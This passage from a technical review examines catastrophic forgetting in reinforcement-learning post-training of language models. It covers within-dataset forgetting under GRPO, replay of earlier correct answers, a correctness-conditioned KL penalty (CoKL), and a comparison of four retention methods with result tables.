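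Kumar's toy experiment helps to explain when RL causes forgetting. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing with 88.7 per cent accuracy. GRPO then trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, and its accuracy on clothing fell to 16.7 per cent. With the penalty on random inputs, accuracy on clothing stayed at 86.4 per cent, almost the same as with replaying real clothing pictures (86.6). Shenfeld and colleagues had used nearly the same tasks in 2025 and found that RL caused less forgetting than ordinary SFT. But their network had learned both digits and clothing before RL began. Kumar's started at 52.4 per cent on digits, close to chance, and went through 60,000 pictures 20 times. RL therefore had to build a new skill in Kumar's network, while in Shenfeld's it mostly adjusted an existing one. This fits Chen and colleagues' simulations, in which RL protected less against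 forgetting when the new behaviour was further from what the policy could already do.

### Forgetting within a single dataset

A model can also forget during RL when the task never changes. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (November 2026), Shen, Milani and colleagues studied runs that drew prompts at random from one fixed dataset. GRPO learns only from problems for which the model produces both right and wrong answers, so the problems that affect training change as the model does, and so do the answers it learns from. A problem may therefore have no effect on training for a long time while other problems change the shared weights. If the model then stops producing correct answers to that problem, RL has nothing to reinforce and can't restore the lost skill.

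To measure this, the team follows the success rate of each problem over training. Let $m(q,t)$ be the success rate on problem $q$ at checkpoint $t$, and $m^*(q,t)$ the highest rate up to that point. Averaged over problems,

$$\text{attained gain} = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t) - m(q,0)], \qquad \text{unrecovered loss} = \mathbb{E}_q[m^*(q,t) - m(q,t)]$$

The change in average accuracy is the gain minus the loss. If success on a problem rises from 20 to 70 per cent and then falls to 50, the gain is 50 points, the loss is 20 and the net change is 30. Average accuracy can therefore rise even when the model forgets a lot.

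Shen and colleagues then isolated the effect of data order. They saved every answer with a positive advantage from a GRPO run and used SFT to train two fresh copies of the starting model on these answers, with the same settings. One copy received the answers in their original order and the other in random order.

| Task, model and order | pass@1 | pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
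| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B, original | 23.2 | 51.9 | 15.6 | 7.9 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B, random | 26.0 | 59.4 | 14.0 | 3.6 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B, original | 53.2 | 71.2 | 41.8 | 12.4 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B, random | 57.0 | 77.6 | 37.5 | 4.3 |

The original order produced more forgetting in all six combinations of task and model, lower pass@64 in five, and lower pass@1 in four. Since the two copies trained on the same answers, the order alone caused the difference. Training on the model's own answers, which *Retaining by Doing* identified as the source of RL's low forgetting, can therefore also cause forgetting when those answers keep changing.

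Real RL can't train on answers in random order, because the later answers don't exist yet. The team instead replays earlier successes. At each step, the method adds the average log-probability of some stored correct answers, with a weight of 0.1, to the RL objective. It favours problems that the model rarely solves and avoids replaying the same one too soon.

| Task and model | Training | pass@1 | pass@64 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss |
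|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | RL | 34.4 | 68.8 | 28.2 | 17.5 |
| | RL with replay | 41.3 | 75.5 | 22.1 | 4.5 |
| Coding, Llama 3.2 3B | RL | 60.5 | 69.8 | 45.8 | 9.1 |
| | RL with replay | 59.6 | 77.9 | 42.4 | 6.6 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | RL | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.5 | 0.2 |
| | RL with replay | 58.6 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 1.7 |

Replay raised pass@64 in all eight combinations the team tested. In mathematics and coding it also reduced new learning, as measured by the attained gain, but the smaller loss usually made up for this. Forgetting can also stop new learning. On letter-arithmetic puzzles, where each letter stands for a digit, progress without replay largely stopped within 150 steps because almost no problem still had both right and wrong answers.

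A KL penalty towards the starting model gave mixed results. In coding, it preserved most of the model's pass@64, which was already close to its maximum before RL. In mathematics, the model had more left to learn, and the penalty led to smaller gains and more unrecovered loss than replay at the same learning rate. Luo's explanation does not apply here, because the prompts were the right ones. The problem was that the reference policy had never had the skills the model gained during RL.

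The learning rate mattered too. On mathematics, ordinary RL collapsed at learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-6}$, while training with replay stayed stable. Adding a KL penalty did not consistently prevent the collapse. Luo and colleagues used $5\times10^{-6}$ for all their RL runs. That rate may have suited their different models and tasks, but a lower one might have reduced the forgetting they observed.

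### A penalty on correct answers only

A KL penalty also preserves a model's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University published in August, separates the part worth keeping. Let $Z$ be the probability that a policy answers correctly, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be the policy restricted to correct and to incorrect answers. The forward KL then splits into three terms:

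$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,Z_\theta) + Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^+_\theta) + (1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^-_\theta)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,Z_\theta)$ compares only the chances of being right or wrong. This term discourages the model from becoming more accurate, and the last term keeps its wrong answers as they were. The team's method, CoKL (correctness-conditioned KL), penalises only $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^+_\theta)$.

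Suppose the reference gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and is wrong the rest of the time. If training raises them to 0.72 and 0.24, the full forward KL is 1.27 nats, but CoKL is zero because the ratio between the correct answers is still 3 to 1. If training instead produces 0.95 and 0.01, the model is just as accurate, but CoKL is 0.59 nats because the second answer has almost disappeared.

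CoKL therefore removes the limit that an ordinary KL penalty places on correctness. The team proves that the optimal policy under CoKL is always correct, for any $\beta$, provided the reward and the penalty use the same prompts.

Before RL, the reference model answers a separate set of prompts, and the team stores the answers that pass a check. During RL, the penalty raises the probability of these stored answers and lowers the probability of the current model's correct answers to the same prompts. The two effects cancel when the model's correct answers have the same distribution as the reference's. If the model gets every answer to a prompt wrong, only the first effect remains, and the method becomes replay of the stored answers.

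The team trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat. The table scales mathematics scores so that 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty. It scales chat scores the opposite way, with 0 before chat training and 100 after chat training without a penalty.

| Penalty | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
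|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 68.4 | 85.2 | 26.4 | 101.8 | −340.1 | 78.3 |
| Forward KL | 70.9 | 92.6 | 72.9 | 98.1 | 45.3 | 101.7 |
| Replay of correct answers | 73.6 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 98.4 | 43.1 | 103.7 |
| CoKL | 72.4 | 100.5 | 75.1 | 101.5 | 45.8 | 104.0 |

CoKL had the best average score across mathematics and chat at every model size, but only by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The direction of KL made a much larger difference. With reverse KL, the usual choice in RL, the 4-billion-parameter model lost more than four times as much mathematics as it did without a penalty. This figure is so high partly because the scale magnifies differences when unpenalised training does little damage. Even with CoKL, the model lost more than half as much as it did without a penalty.

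The theorem about the cap can't fully explain CoKL's advantage, because here the reward came from chat prompts and the penalty came from other prompts. The team also tried adding a term that raised the model's accuracy on those other prompts whenever it fell below the reference's. The added term lowered the chat score by 2 to 8 points without consistently improving mathematics.

### How the four methods compare

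The methods differ in what they preserve and on which inputs they preserve it. The last column compares how much the model newly learns with each method to how much it learns with the same RL algorithm alone.

| Method | What it anchors | Inputs | New learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | Weights that moved most on earlier tasks | None | 69.7 against 70.1 on average right after each task (4B) |
| CFA | The original model's next-token predictions | Random tokens | 87.0 against 78.7 on Navigation, 98.5 against 99.0 on MedBookVQA (2B) |
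| Replay | Correct answers from earlier in the run | Prompts from the current task | Attained gain of 22.1 against 28.2, but final pass@1 of 41.3 against 34.4 (8B, mathematics) |
| CoKL | Relative probabilities of the reference's correct answers | Separate prompts with answers that can be checked | 100.5 to 104.0 against 100 in chat |

Unlike the very strong KL penalty that OpenAI tried for InstructGPT, none of the methods greatly reduced final performance on the new task, and some improved it. A penalty that applies only to selected weights, inputs or answers leaves the model freer to change elsewhere. But each method's developers chose its settings, and the methods may reduce performance more on harder tasks.

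The choice of inputs depends on what a developer wants to protect. CoKL suits a known skill whose answers a program can check, and Shen's replay suits skills the model acquires during the run. Neither is designed to protect an ability for which the developer has no prompts. CFA can do so, though less reliably when the ability is close to the new task. CPO needs no inputs, but it protects only the weights that moved during earlier tasks in the sequence, so it protects nothing during the first task.

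This last limitation affects the only direct comparison of these methods, Kumar and colleagues' test of CPO against CFA. Each of their runs had a single task, so they split it into three parts and let CPO protect the weights that had moved most in the earlier parts. These were the weights the model was using to learn the new task, and they may not have been the ones its old abilities depended on. In the 8-billion-parameter model, CPO's worst drop was 64.7 per cent after the medical questions and 44.6 per cent after the puzzles. These results are strong evidence against using CPO in this way, but they provide little evidence about how CFA would perform on the sequence of tasks for which Luo and colleagues designed CPO.
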